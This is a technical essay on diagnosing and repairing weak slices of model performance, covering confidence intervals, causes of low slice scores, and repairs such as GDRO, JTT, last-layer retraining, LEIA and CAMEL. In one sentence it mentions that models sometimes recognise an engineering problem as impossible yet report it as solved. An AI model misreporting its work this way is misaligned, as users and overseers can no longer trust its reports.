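Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations in which they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. They recommend a Bayesian or Wilson interval, either of which takes a few lines of code.

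The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising. It uses the spread expected at each candidate value, whereas the usual formula uses the spread at the observed score. With z = 1.96, its ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Bhetwal, Bastakoti and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Local LLMs for Natural-Language-to-SQL Querying in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*, report this interval for every slice. They asked four small language models to turn 60 questions about a drug-manufacturing database into SQL, the standard language for database queries. Eighteen of the questions were hard. These are the shares of hard questions for which the two best models wrote valid SQL that used only permitted tables:

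| Model | Valid queries | Share | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 15 of 18 | 83.3% | 66.1–100.5% | 60.8–94.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 of 18 | 94.4% | 83.9–105.0% | 74.2–99.0% |

The gap of 11 points comes from two questions. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.60, so two equally good models would differ at least this much 60% of the time. The data can't show which model is better on hard questions. They also don't establish that hard questions are a weak slice for Qwen, which wrote valid SQL for all 18 easy ones (p = 0.23). A third model, Mistral 7B, managed 8 of 18 easy questions and 1 of 18 hard ones. This is much stronger evidence of a weak slice (p = 0.018), although a Bonferroni correction for the three models would raise the p-value to just over 0.05.

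Bhetwal and colleagues estimate that confirming a five-point difference between the two leading models would take several hundred to a thousand questions per model. They warn that valid SQL can return the wrong rows. Over all 60 questions, the overlap between the returned rows and the correct rows, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.34 for Qwen and 0.30 for Llama.

Two problems remain even with a Wilson interval. First, questions may not be independent. Ten rewordings of one database question give much less information than ten different questions, and Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard adjustment for such clusters also fails on small samples. Second, if a group is picked because its result is extreme, an ordinary interval for that group contains the truth less often than it should, a problem that *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026)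 describes in clinical trials. In the example of 20 equal slices, the Wilson interval for the worst slice excludes the true 80% whenever that slice has 34 or fewer right answers, so a nominal 95% interval would miss the truth 47% of the time.

When developers can't get fresh data, they can use results from the other slices to help estimate the score on one slice. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) splits the expected squared error of an estimate into its variance and the square of its bias. A raw score on 50 questions has no bias, but its variance is about 32 squared points. The average over all 1,000 questions has a variance of less than 2, but its bias is the difference between the average and the slice's true score. If that difference is 3 points, the average is the better estimate, with an expected squared error of about 11. If it is 15 points, the average's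 expected squared error is over 225, so the raw score is better.

A biased estimate can be more accurate than raw group scores when groups are small, as *SureMap* (2024) explains. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. Such methods help rank candidate slices, but they can pull a truly weak slice's estimated score towards the average, so they can't replace a fresh measurement of the slice a team intends to patch.

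### Six causes and the evidence for each

Testing on fresh data can rule out luck, but it doesn't show what caused the low score. A faulty scorer, for instance, will wrongly reject the same kind of answer every time.

A slice may also score badly just because it contains more hard inputs. In the earlier set of 10,000 queries, the system answered 90% of simple queries and 50% of complex ones correctly. If 40% of the queries from one office are complex, the expected accuracy there is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%. An office that scores 74% has no problem specific to it, and the team should work on complex queries everywhere. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) generalizes this idea by reweighting the whole population to match a subgroup's inputs or right answers before comparing the two.

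For a slice that is still weak after this comparison, the main causes are these:

| Cause | Evidence for it | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training examples | Such inputs are rare in the training data, and accuracy rises as the developer adds more | Add examples |
| Spurious feature | Changing only that feature changes the prediction | Add examples that break the link, or retrain to ignore it |
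| Missing skill | The model fails on repeated attempts and when it gets the difficult step alone | Teach the skill, or give the step to another tool |
| Wrong labels | Experts who haven't seen the recorded answer disagree with it | Correct the labels |
| Scoring or format fault | The raw output contains the right answer, but the scorer rejects it | Repair the output or the scorer |
| Unanswerable question | Experts who see only the model's input can't answer either | Supply the missing information, or let the model decline |

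The last three should be checked first, because a person can often find them by reading a few dozen failures. They also limit what any patch can achieve. If 10% of the recorded answers in a slice are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%. If a database question is about the "best" customers and nothing defines "best", training on the recorded answer fits the model to one annotator's interpretation. A confident answer doesn't show that a question is answerable, since models sometimes detect that an engineering problem is impossible and still report it as solved.

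To tell whether a spurious feature or a shortage of examples is causing the errors, a developer can compare the model's predictions on inputs that differ only in the suspected feature, such as the same skin lesion with and without a bandage. If the prediction stays the same, the feature probably isn't the cause. A shortage is harder to confirm as the cause, because a small count in the training data doesn't show that more examples would help. The developer can test this directly by training on increasing numbers of examples from the slice and measuring the model's accuracy on it.

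One useful test of whether a model lacks a skill is to let it try each problem many times. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) did this in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* with a partly trained language model at the Chinese company Baidu. On MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, the model was right in 7.5% of single attempts but solved 76% of the problems within 128 attempts, so it could reach many solutions that it rarely produced on the first try. On the harder AIME 2026 problems, it solved none even with 128 attempts each, which suggests that it lacked the skill. The researchers later trained it on data aimed at this weakness.

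Xu and colleagues point out in *Phantom Gains* that if a model fails all 128 attempts, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 2.3%, but not necessarily zero. The test is useless on multiple-choice questions, because random guessing will almost always pick the right option within 128 tries.

A slice can also fail for two reasons. In the drug-manufacturing study, the medical model Meditron 7B produced almost no SQL. It could read only 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) at a time, and the description of the database took up nearly all of them. When Bhetwal and colleagues shortened the description, the number of answers containing SQL rose from 1 to 28 out of 30. But all 28 were invalid. Some named tables that didn't exist, and others used the syntax of a different database system. The model also lacked the skill to write valid queries for this database, which the input limit had hidden.

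### A four-part description of a slice

A label such as "reasoning" or "hard database questions" covers several of these causes, so it does little to help distinguish them. Li and colleagues instead give each test question a four-part description and define a slice as the questions that share a description.

| Part | What it records | Example for a database question |
|---|---|---|
| Background condition | The information the model has to work from | A description of seven tables |
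| Task type | What the user wants | A query written from a question |
| Solving operation | The steps that lead to the answer | Joining three tables, then comparing two years |
| Output constraint | The form of the answer and how the scorer judges it | SQL that runs and returns the right rows |

They applied this to questions from 16 benchmarks. Two language models labelled each question independently, and people settled the disagreements. A developer can then hold three parts fixed and vary the fourth. If the system fails on three-table questions when it has to return SQL but succeeds when it can explain the steps in words, the output constraint is a more likely cause than the joins.

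### How a fall in reasoning scores turned out to be a stopping fault

Li and colleagues used the fourth part to explain a large drop on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. After they continued training a language model on 200 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code, its scores rose on 15 of the 16 benchmarks but fell from 47.27% to 25.14% on BBH. The obvious explanation was that the new data had damaged the model's multi-step reasoning.

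They first split the BBH results by output constraint. Accuracy had fallen in every category, including multiple-choice questions, where it dropped from 47.5% to 21.2%. A drop this steep on questions with only a few possible answers made them suspect the format. For 94% of BBH questions, the scorer requires an exact match with the recorded answer.

Next they compared the model's raw responses with the text that reached the scorer, for 5,545 questions with a fixed set of possible answers. That text should have been a short answer such as "(A)", but its median length had grown from 3 characters to 96. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing. About 60% of these additions began with a marker that opens a new web page in Baidu's training data.

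This pointed to the training code. A special end-of-text token separates the documents in the training data, and the model has to learn to produce it to stop. The tokens were in the right places, but the code masked their loss, meaning it ignored the model's errors in predicting them. The model therefore had the tokens in its input but never learned to produce them.

Li and colleagues repeated the training with the loss restored on that one token. They kept the data and all other settings the same. BBH rose to 66.44%, well above the score before the continued training. The results on the 5,545 questions show why:

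| | Before continued training | With the loss masked | With the loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text begins with the right answer | 50.4% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| Scorer accepts such a text | 99.8% | 37.3% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy (product of the two) | 50.3% | 25.9% | 69.1% |

The model with the masked loss reached the right answer just as often as the repaired one, and more often than the model before the continued training. Its reasoning scores had fallen only because it didn't stop. The first row slightly overstates this because it counts any text that starts with the right answer, even if the full answer is wrong. For example, one of the listed failures is "(A) and (B)" for a question whose answer was (A). Such cases must be rare, since the scorer accepted nearly all of these texts after the repair.

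A more lenient scorer would also have recovered most of the missing points, but users would still have received answers followed by fragments of web pages. Restoring the loss corrected this behaviour, and several other scores rose too. Accuracy on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, rose from 32.3% to 42.1%, while a few benchmarks fell by less than a point. Adding reasoning data, the natural response to the original hypothesis, would not have fixed the fault.

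### When the scores reward the wrong answer

On BBH, the recorded answers were right and the error was in the model's output. But the weakness that EvalTree found in GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena came from the votes. In a group of sensitive requests, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked below Zephyr 7B and Alpaca 13B, two much weaker models. Because this ranking was implausible, Zeng and colleagues read the requests and saw that many were for toxic content.

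They then ran the requests through an automatic moderation tool. It flagged 19.5% of the group's requests as toxic, compared with 4.7% across the site, and the real shares are probably higher because the tool misses many toxic requests. When only one of the two answers was toxic, voters in this group preferred the toxic answer or called a tie 97.37% of the time.

That figure is consistent with 37 out of only 38 pairs, in which case the 87% who chose the toxic answer outright would be 33 of the 38. Even with so few pairs, the Wilson interval for the 87% runs from 73% to 94%, far above the 51% across the site. So the preference is very unlikely to be luck, and collecting more votes of the same kind would only make the false weakness look more certain. A developer who wants the model to keep refusing such requests should remove them from the ranking or score them by a rule that counts an appropriate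 refusal as a good answer.

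## Retraining a classifier so that it stops failing on a slice

Retraining can often repair a slice that is weak because it has too few training examples or because the model relies on a spurious feature. The repairs that need less computation change how much each example counts during training, or retrain only the last layer of the network. CAMEL, the model-patching method of Goel and colleagues, needs more because it also trains a second network to generate new images. The repairs also differ in how many slice labels they need, which in practice often matters more than the amount of computation.

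Researchers often test these repairs on Waterbirds, whose training images fall into four slices:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all 4,795 images. The 56 images of waterbirds on land have only 1.2% of the weight in that average. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the 4,795 images right.

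### Reweighting and resampling

A developer who has slice labels can balance the slices and train again. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, describe three ways to balance classes, and the same three work for slices:

- Subsetting keeps only as many examples from each slice as the smallest slice has. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 images and discards 95% of the data.
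- Upsampling picks a slice at random and then an image from it. Each waterbird on land then appears about 62 times as often as each landbird on land.
- Upweighting leaves the sampling alone and multiplies the loss on the rarer examples, here by 62 for waterbirds on land. On average, this is equivalent to upsampling.

Without slice labels, the developer can still balance the classes. On Waterbirds, this gives each waterbird about 3.3 times its previous weight, but 95% of the waterbirds are still on water, so the background remains a useful shortcut.

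Balancing can fail because a large network can memorise 56 images. Their loss is then close to zero, so multiplying it by 62 makes little difference. The network can go on using the background for every bird it hasn't memorised. The balancing method also matters. When Hill and colleagues balanced the classes in CelebA, subsetting gave the best worst-slice accuracy and upweighting did very poorly.

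### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GDRO) replaces the average loss with the loss on the worst slice. It looks for the network weights θ that achieve

min over θ of max over z of E[loss(f_θ(x), y) | slice z]

where f_θ(x) is the prediction for input x, y is the right answer, and z ranges over all the slices. The size of a slice doesn't enter the formula, so the 56 waterbirds on land count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

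Training on only the worst slice at each step would be unstable, so the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues trains on every slice but gives each its own weight. At each step, it multiplies each slice's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two slices start with equal weights, their losses stay at 1.0 and 0.2, and η is 0.01. After 100 steps, their weights are 0.69 and 0.31.

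Memorisation is a problem here too, as Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. GDRO therefore needs strong regularisation, which discourages large network weights, and early stopping, which ends training before the network memorises the slice. Sagawa and colleagues also add C/√n to the loss of a slice with n training examples, where the developer chooses the constant C. With C = 1, which Goel and colleagues used for GDRO on Waterbirds, this adds 0.13 for the smallest slice and 0.02 for the largest.

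GDRO needs a slice label for every training and validation example. Even when it gives a good result, the network may still represent the spurious feature. In one comparison, *BiasFlow* (2026) found that the features inside a GDRO model supported a worst-slice accuracy of only 40.7%. Adding the paper's own regularisation of those features raised this to 64.1%.

### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no slice labels for the training examples. It trains a first model, collects the training examples that this model misclassifies, repeats them many times in the training set, and trains a second model on this enlarged set.

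The first model has to be weak, because a fully trained network gets almost every training example right and leaves few errors to give extra weight. A briefly trained network that relies on the background will probably misclassify many of the 240 birds on unusual backgrounds, so its errors can stand in for the missing slice labels. However, the errors will also include images with wrong labels, and JTT will give those extra weight too.

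The developer still has to choose how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassifies, usually by comparing worst-slice accuracy on a validation set with slice labels. For example, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses slice labels to select the final version of every method it compares, including those that don't use the labels in training.

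Another option is to estimate the missing labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes two such methods. SSA uses a small labelled set to predict the spurious feature for all the other examples and then applies GDRO to the predicted slices. GIC learns to predict the feature using a second dataset in which the slices have different proportions.

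### Retraining only the last layer

Most layers of a classifier turn the input into a list of numbers called features. For each class, the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that ordinary training already produces good features for both the bird and the background, and that the only problem is that the last layer gives the background too much weight.

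DFR therefore freezes the earlier layers and trains a new last layer on held-out data with equal numbers from every slice. Training this layer is logistic regression on fixed features, so it takes far less compute than retraining the network. Only the held-out data needs slice labels. According to Delzer and Bender, a held-out set a quarter the size of the training set was enough in the original experiments to get results similar to GDRO's.

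Later researchers found that retraining the last layer sometimes helped even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues first suspected that ordinary training squeezes the features of each class together around the majority slice and that held-out data avoids this, but they measured no such squeezing within the usual training time. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately in the original training data and in the held-out data, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data, and it reduced performance on the worst slice when the held-out data was less balanced.

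Retraining helps mainly because the slices are balanced, so finding more held-out examples of the weak slice is worth a developer's effort. Balance also explains some earlier successes. In the standard Waterbirds validation set, each type of bird appears almost equally often on land and on water, so retraining on it removes most of the link between bird and background without slice labels. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), a variant for unlabelled slices, gets a similar effect by giving more weight to held-out examples on which the original model did badly. Equal numbers are not always best, though, since worst-slice accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the slices approached equal size.

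*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) lists three weaknesses of DFR. It requires slice labels, a handful of examples can't represent all the variety within a slice, and each additional spurious feature divides the data into smaller slices. With two classes, one yes-or-no feature gives four slices, and three such features give 16.

### LEIA: a correction without slice labels

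Another problem with all the methods that use slice labels is that nobody may know about the slice that matters. Suppose the data has two slices and a developer knows about only one. Ordinary training minimises a weighted sum of the losses on both. Any model with a lower loss on the known slice than the ordinarily trained model must have a higher loss on the unknown one, since otherwise its weighted sum would be below the minimum. GDRO on the known slice alone will therefore either gain nothing over ordinary training or harm the other slice.

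Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Beyond Known Groups with Low-rank Adaptation*, introduced LEIA for this situation. In a revised version, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), they call the method MARLA and prove that any division into two or more slices has at least one slice for which this dilemma arises. The equations and results below are those of the revised version. The method has four steps:

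1. Train a model in the ordinary way on 80% of the training data.
2. Run it on the other 20% and give each example a weight proportional to exp(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model assigned to the right class and γ is a constant.
3. Find the k directions in which the features of these weighted examples vary most. Mathematically, they are the leading eigenvectors of the weighted covariance matrix.
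4. Freeze the model and learn a correction to its class scores that uses only those directions.

With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of one with p = 0.9. The corrected scores are

f(x) + Aᵀ Vᵀ e(x)

where f(x) is the original scores, e(x) is the features, V contains the k directions, and A is the small matrix that the method learns. A starts at zero, so training begins from the original model's exact behaviour. ResNet-50, a common image network, has 2,048 features, so its last layer has 4,096 weights for two classes. A correction along ten directions has only 20.

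The weights have the same form as AFR's, except that AFR also adjusts for class size. The main difference is that AFR retrains the whole last layer, while Gourabathina and colleagues restrict the changes to it. To test whether this restriction helps, they compared their method with a version that could change the entire layer. On Waterbirds, worst-slice accuracy was 90.1% with the restriction and 82.0% without it. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, it was 75.3% with the restriction and 56.4% without it.

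The restriction works only if the errors lie along a few directions. In an artificial task with K weak slices that each needed a different direction, worst-slice accuracy recovered fully only when the number of directions, k, reached K. The method also can't add a feature the network never learned, and mislabelled examples can shift the directions away from the real weakness.

### How these repairs compare

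Gourabathina and colleagues tested their method against 24 others, with and without slice labels in the validation data used for tuning. These are some of the worst-slice accuracies:

| Method | Slice labels for tuning | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| JTT | No | 71.2% | 48.3% | 51.0% | 65.1% |
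| JTT | Yes | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% | 72.6% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | No | 89.0% | 73.7% | 64.4% | 63.8% |
| LEIA, revised as MARLA | No | 90.1% | 82.8% | 71.6% | 69.7% |
| LEIA, revised as MARLA | Yes | 90.7% | 85.0% | 72.9% | 69.6% |

JTT works well when the developer can tune it on the right slices, but without slice labels it does worse than ordinary training on three of these four datasets. The figures for JTT with labels come from its original paper, so other differences in set-up may explain some of the gap between its results with and without labels. LEIA performs almost as well without the labels as with them.

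Tuning a method with labels for only some groups can also reduce its accuracy. CivilComments is a set of online comments in which toxicity correlates with mentions of demographic groups. When the researchers tuned AFR using labels for only one group, such as Muslims, its worst-slice accuracy across all groups was about 38%, compared with 48% for ordinary training and 68.7% for AFR with every group labelled. LEIA scored between 65% and 67%, and it had the best result in six of nine tests with partial labels across four datasets. But with all the slices labelled for tuning, GIC reached 89.4% on CelebA and AFR reached 73.4% on MultiNLI, both about four points above LEIA.

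All of these methods work less well when the weak slice is tiny. For most of their tests, Delzer and Bender used 800 training images and 200 validation images, with the spurious feature matching the class in up to 98% of cases. At 98%, each minority slice had eight training images and two validation images. If DFR balances four slices at that size, it can train on at most 32 images. With two validation images, a slice's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes it almost impossible to choose good settings.

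In these conditions, methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally beat GDRO and DFR. One such method, RR-ClArC, estimates the direction of the spurious feature inside the network and penalises the model's sensitivity to it. Delzer and Bender also tried to produce slice labels automatically by clustering heat maps of the pixels that influenced each decision. The clustering worked poorly for complex features and very small slices.

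Last-layer retraining is a sensible first attempt when slice labels are available for a few hundred held-out examples. It is quick, and if it fails even with well-balanced data, the features probably lack the necessary information and the whole network needs retraining. LEIA is the better starting point when the slices are unknown. For large models that handle both images and text, *Project Probe Aggregate* (2025) also trains without slice labels and adjusts less than 0.01% of the parameters.

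### CAMEL, stage one: translating between slices

Reweighting can only reuse the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land. CAMEL creates more by changing the backgrounds in other waterbird pictures. It does this with a CycleGAN, an image generator that learns to translate between two collections of pictures without matched pairs.

For the landbirds, one generator turns pictures with land backgrounds into pictures with water backgrounds, and another does the reverse. Two more networks, the discriminators, learn to distinguish real pictures from generated ones, while the generators learn to produce pictures that the discriminators classify as real. This training alone would allow a generator to replace the bird along with the background. CycleGAN therefore adds a cycle loss, which penalizes differences between the original picture and the result of translating it to water and back.

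Goel and colleagues trained a separate CycleGAN for each class. Because a landbird CycleGAN is trained only on landbirds, its discriminator could easily reject an output that looked like a duck. The training sets were small. For Waterbirds, one CycleGAN was trained on 56 pictures per slice and the other on 184. The one for skin lesions was trained on 100 pictures of benign lesions with bandages and 100 without.

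### CAMEL, stage two: the loss

The second stage trains the classifier with a variant of GDRO plus a penalty for inconsistent predictions:

L = average over classes y of [max over slices z in y of E(loss | z)] + λ · L_c

GDRO uses the highest slice loss across all classes, while the first term of CAMEL's loss averages the highest slice loss from each class. Suppose the losses are 0.1 and 0.6 for the two landbird slices and 0.9 and 0.2 for the two waterbird slices. The GDRO loss is 0.9, which depends only on waterbirds. CAMEL's first term is (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75, which depends on both classes, so training improves both even if one is harder.

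The penalty L_c uses the generated images. For each training image x, the CycleGANs supply one version x̃_z for each of the k slices in its class. If m is the average of the classifier's predictions for these versions, then

L_s = (1/k) Σ KL(f(x̃_z) ‖ m), summed over the slices z

L_t = KL(f(x) ‖ m)

L_c = ½ E[L_s + L_t]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. The self-consistency loss L_s compares the generated versions with each other. The translation-consistency loss L_t compares the original image with the average of the generated versions, so that the classifier learns to ignore marks left by the generator.

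Suppose the classifier gives "landbird" a probability of 0.9 for the version on land and 0.5 for the version on water. The mean is 0.7, and the two divergences from it are

0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.116

0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.087

L_s is their average, about 0.10 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). If the prediction for the original photograph is also 0.9, L_t is 0.116 and this image contributes about 0.11 to L_c. The search for good settings on Waterbirds chose λ = 100, which makes the penalty about 11, compared with an ordinary loss of 0.69 for predicting the right class with probability 0.5. Predictions of 0.72 and 0.68 would have a self-consistency loss of only about 0.001, so the penalty pushes the two predictions very close together.

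The penalty doesn't depend on the correct label, so it would be zero if the classifier gave "landbird" a probability of 0.1 for all three images. The first term of the loss is needed to make the predictions correct as well as consistent.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Goel and colleagues' main theorem concerns the mutual information I(Ŷ; Z | [X]), which is zero when the classifier meets their condition Ŷ ⊥ Z | [X] and grows as the slice reveals more about the prediction. For a class with two slices, the theorem states that

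I(Ŷ; Z | [X]) ≤ E[(√L_s + √G₁ + √G₂)²]

where G₁ and G₂ are the CycleGAN's losses on the two slices. If all three losses reach zero, the prediction no longer depends on the slice.

How tight the bound is depends on the quality of the generator. With two slices, the mutual information can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the classifier is perfectly consistent on generated images but G₁ and G₂ are both 0.1, the bound is 0.40 nats, which still permits a strong dependence on the slice. The proof also uses the loss of an ideal discriminator that sees each original together with its translation, whereas the experiments used the original CycleGAN with its default settings. The theorem therefore motivates the penalty, but the experiments have to show whether the penalty works.

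The theorem also assumes that every example has an equally likely counterpart in every other slice of its class. This is reasonable for a bird that could have stood on either background. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption usually doesn't hold for the training data, where some slices are rare, and apply it to a test population in which the slices matter equally. The theorem doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a classifier that gave every image the same answer would also satisfy it.

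### Results on Waterbirds

These are the held-out accuracies for each slice, averaged over three runs:

| Slice | Ordinary training | GDRO | CAMEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 98.92% | 94.46% | 90.84% |
| Landbirds on water | 75.12% | 83.81% | 90.40% |
| Waterbirds on land | 72.71% | 88.19% | 89.69% |
| Waterbirds on water | 94.95% | 92.36% | 89.58% |
| Overall | 86.31% | 89.39% | 90.89% |
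| Worst slice | 72.71% | 83.81% | 89.12% |

CAMEL's worst-slice figure is slightly below its lowest slice average, presumably because a different slice was worst in different runs.

CAMEL made accuracy almost equal across the four slices, but it lowered accuracy on the two large ones, by eight points for landbirds on land and five for waterbirds on water. Overall accuracy rose only because the test set splits each kind of bird equally between land and water backgrounds. If the test set had the same proportions as the training set, ordinary training would score 96.8% overall, GDRO 93.5% and CAMEL 90.5%. For landbirds alone, CAMEL gives more correct answers than ordinary training only if more than about 35% of them appear over water, compared with 5% in the training data.

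A developer should therefore estimate how common the weak slice is in use, and how serious its errors are, before accepting lower accuracy on large slices to improve it. The same trade occurred on CelebA, where Goel and colleagues had removed most images of dark-haired women from the training data to strengthen the link between hair colour and sex. CAMEL raised worst-slice accuracy from 62.2% to 83.9% but lowered accuracy on blond women from 98.1% to 91.1%. GDRO reached 82.2% on the worst slice, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, so CAMEL's advantage over it could be due to chance.

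On an artificial task with handwritten digits, the researchers also estimated how much information about the slice the classifier's features contained within each class. The estimate was 0.67 nats for ordinary training, out of a maximum of 0.69, compared with 0.33 for GDRO and 0.02 for CAMEL. GDRO had improved accuracy on the weak slices but left much of the slice information in the features, which agrees with the result in *BiasFlow*.

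### Results on skin cancer

GDRO can do little on the skin-cancer data, because there are no malignant lesions with bandages for it to give more weight to. CAMEL instead used its CycleGAN to edit the images of benign lesions, adding or removing bandages.

Worst-slice accuracy was 77.45% with CAMEL, compared with 65.59% for ordinary training and 64.97% for GDRO. The AUC stayed at about 0.92, so it did not reflect this improvement.

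These figures depend heavily on how the researchers chose the settings:

| Method | Worst-slice accuracy, settings chosen by worst slice | Worst-slice accuracy, settings chosen by AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.59% | 52.93% |
| GDRO | 64.97% | 51.23% |
| CAMEL | 77.45% | 66.67% |

CAMEL is ahead in both columns. But when the settings were chosen by AUC, it did only about as well as ordinary training with settings chosen the better way. A developer without slice labels for validation could therefore lose most of the benefit. The paper's appendix also describes these as results on the validation set, which Goel and colleagues used to choose the settings, so the figures in the first column are probably somewhat optimistic for all three methods.

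The researchers pasted bandages from benign images onto malignant lesions to examine the dangerous case. In a heat map for one of these images, the ordinary model focused on the bandage and the patched model on the lesion. This supports the explanation, but a heat map doesn't show how often the patched model recognises a cancer next to a bandage.

### How much the generated images contribute

Goel and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, λ, on Waterbirds and replaced the CycleGAN with simpler alternatives. One alternative compared predictions for random pairs of images from different slices of a class. Another used standard alterations such as rotations, flips and colour changes. These were the worst-slice accuracies:

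| Images in the penalty | λ = 20 | λ = 50 | λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 74.22% | 71.88% | 74.22% |
| Standard alterations | 87.50% | 88.54% | 79.17% |
| CycleGAN (CAMEL) | 82.03% | 83.33% | 89.06% |
| CycleGAN and standard alterations | 89.06% | 90.62% | 53.45% |

CAMEL needs a strong penalty, as the theory predicts. A standard alteration doesn't change the slice and may damage the evidence for the class, so forcing very similar predictions on such images eventually does harm. Random pairs show different birds, so there is no reason for their predictions to match exactly.

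At its best setting, however, the version with standard alterations came within about half a point of CAMEL. Its largest gap between slices was 6.5 points, compared with 3.1 for CAMEL. For a developer who mainly wants better worst-slice accuracy, rotations and flips with a moderate penalty are worth trying before training an image generator. Combining both kinds of image gave the best result at λ = 50 and the worst at λ = 200, so the combined version needs careful tuning.

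Adding the CycleGAN's generated images to ordinary training also helped little. Goel and colleagues measured a worst-slice accuracy of 76.88% with the images, four points higher than without them. Most of CAMEL's gain therefore depended on the loss used in the second stage.

### Where CAMEL doesn't fit

CAMEL needs slice labels to train the CycleGANs and the classifier, and again to choose the settings. It also needs real examples from both of the slices that each CycleGAN translates between, so Goel and colleagues could not apply it to the malignant lesions.

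The CycleGANs were also a weak point. Their training was unstable on CelebA, and the researchers had to look through samples from several stages of training to pick a usable generator. A generator can also leave artefacts, such as a faint texture on every picture it makes. If this texture appears mainly on birds moved to water, the classifier may come to associate it with that slice. The translation-consistency loss discourages this but can't restore details that the generator has erased, such as the edge of a lesion.

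A better generator would not help when the difference between slices affects the right answer, as with the subtle fractures that the hip-fracture model missed. Translating a subtle fracture into an obvious one would add evidence that the model must learn to do without. A feature can also be misleading for one class and informative for another, as Delzer and Bender point out about methods that remove a feature from the network. Before requiring equal predictions, a developer should ask a specialist whether the right answer would stay the same if only that feature changed.

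### From CycleGANs to diffusion models

Newer work on generating such images mostly uses diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), one of the methods in Delzer and Bender's comparison, uses a diffusion model to find out what the classifier relies on, so no one has to name the spurious feature beforehand.

CFKD looks for a small change to a training image that makes the classifier switch its answer. It adjusts the image through the diffusion model instead of altering pixels directly, which keeps the change realistic. A teacher, normally a human expert, then decides whether the true class has changed. Suppose the classifier switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" because a watermark in the corner has become darker. The mouth is the same, so the teacher keeps the label "not smiling", and CFKD adds the altered image to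 the training data with that label. If the person in the altered image is smiling, CFKD discards the image. The developer then retrains the classifier and can repeat the process.

The added images tend to fall into the rare slices, because that is where the spurious feature and the right answer disagree. Unlike GDRO and DFR, CFKD can therefore work even if a slice, such as malignant lesions with bandages, has no examples at all.

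Delzer and Bender found CFKD the most consistently effective of the five methods they compared. Bender helped develop CFKD, so a comparison by another group would be stronger evidence. CFKD also takes an expert's time, since somebody has to judge every generated image, although experiments often use an unbiased model as the teacher instead. The work grows quickly with the number of classes, because each generated image tests a switch between only two of them.

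## Patches that limit their own reach

On Waterbirds, CAMEL's repair lowered accuracy on the largest slice by eight points. A developer can limit losses like this by making a smaller change to the model, though this still affects every input, or by applying the change only to inputs from the target slice. The second approach needs a gate, a component that determines whether the patch applies to each input.

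### Mixing old and new weights

The method that Ilharco and colleagues used to patch CLIP is called PAINT, short for "patching with interpolation". It first fine-tunes the original weights θ_old on the weak task, which gives θ_new, and then mixes the two:

θ_patched = (1 − α) · θ_old + α · θ_new

The mixing coefficient α ranges from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the fine-tuned model). If a weight was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.30 after, α = 0.4 sets it to 0.24. To choose α, the researchers measured accuracy on held-out data from the weak task and from a supported task (one the model already did well), usually ImageNet. They kept the α with the highest average accuracy across the two tasks.

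When one network is a lightly fine-tuned copy of another, accuracy often stays high for every mixture of their weights. This can't be taken for granted, since a network's output is not a linear function of its weights and a mixture of two good networks could easily be useless. On the largest CLIP model, 2,000 training steps per task followed by mixing were enough to produce the gains of 15 to 60 points on the nine weak tasks described earlier.

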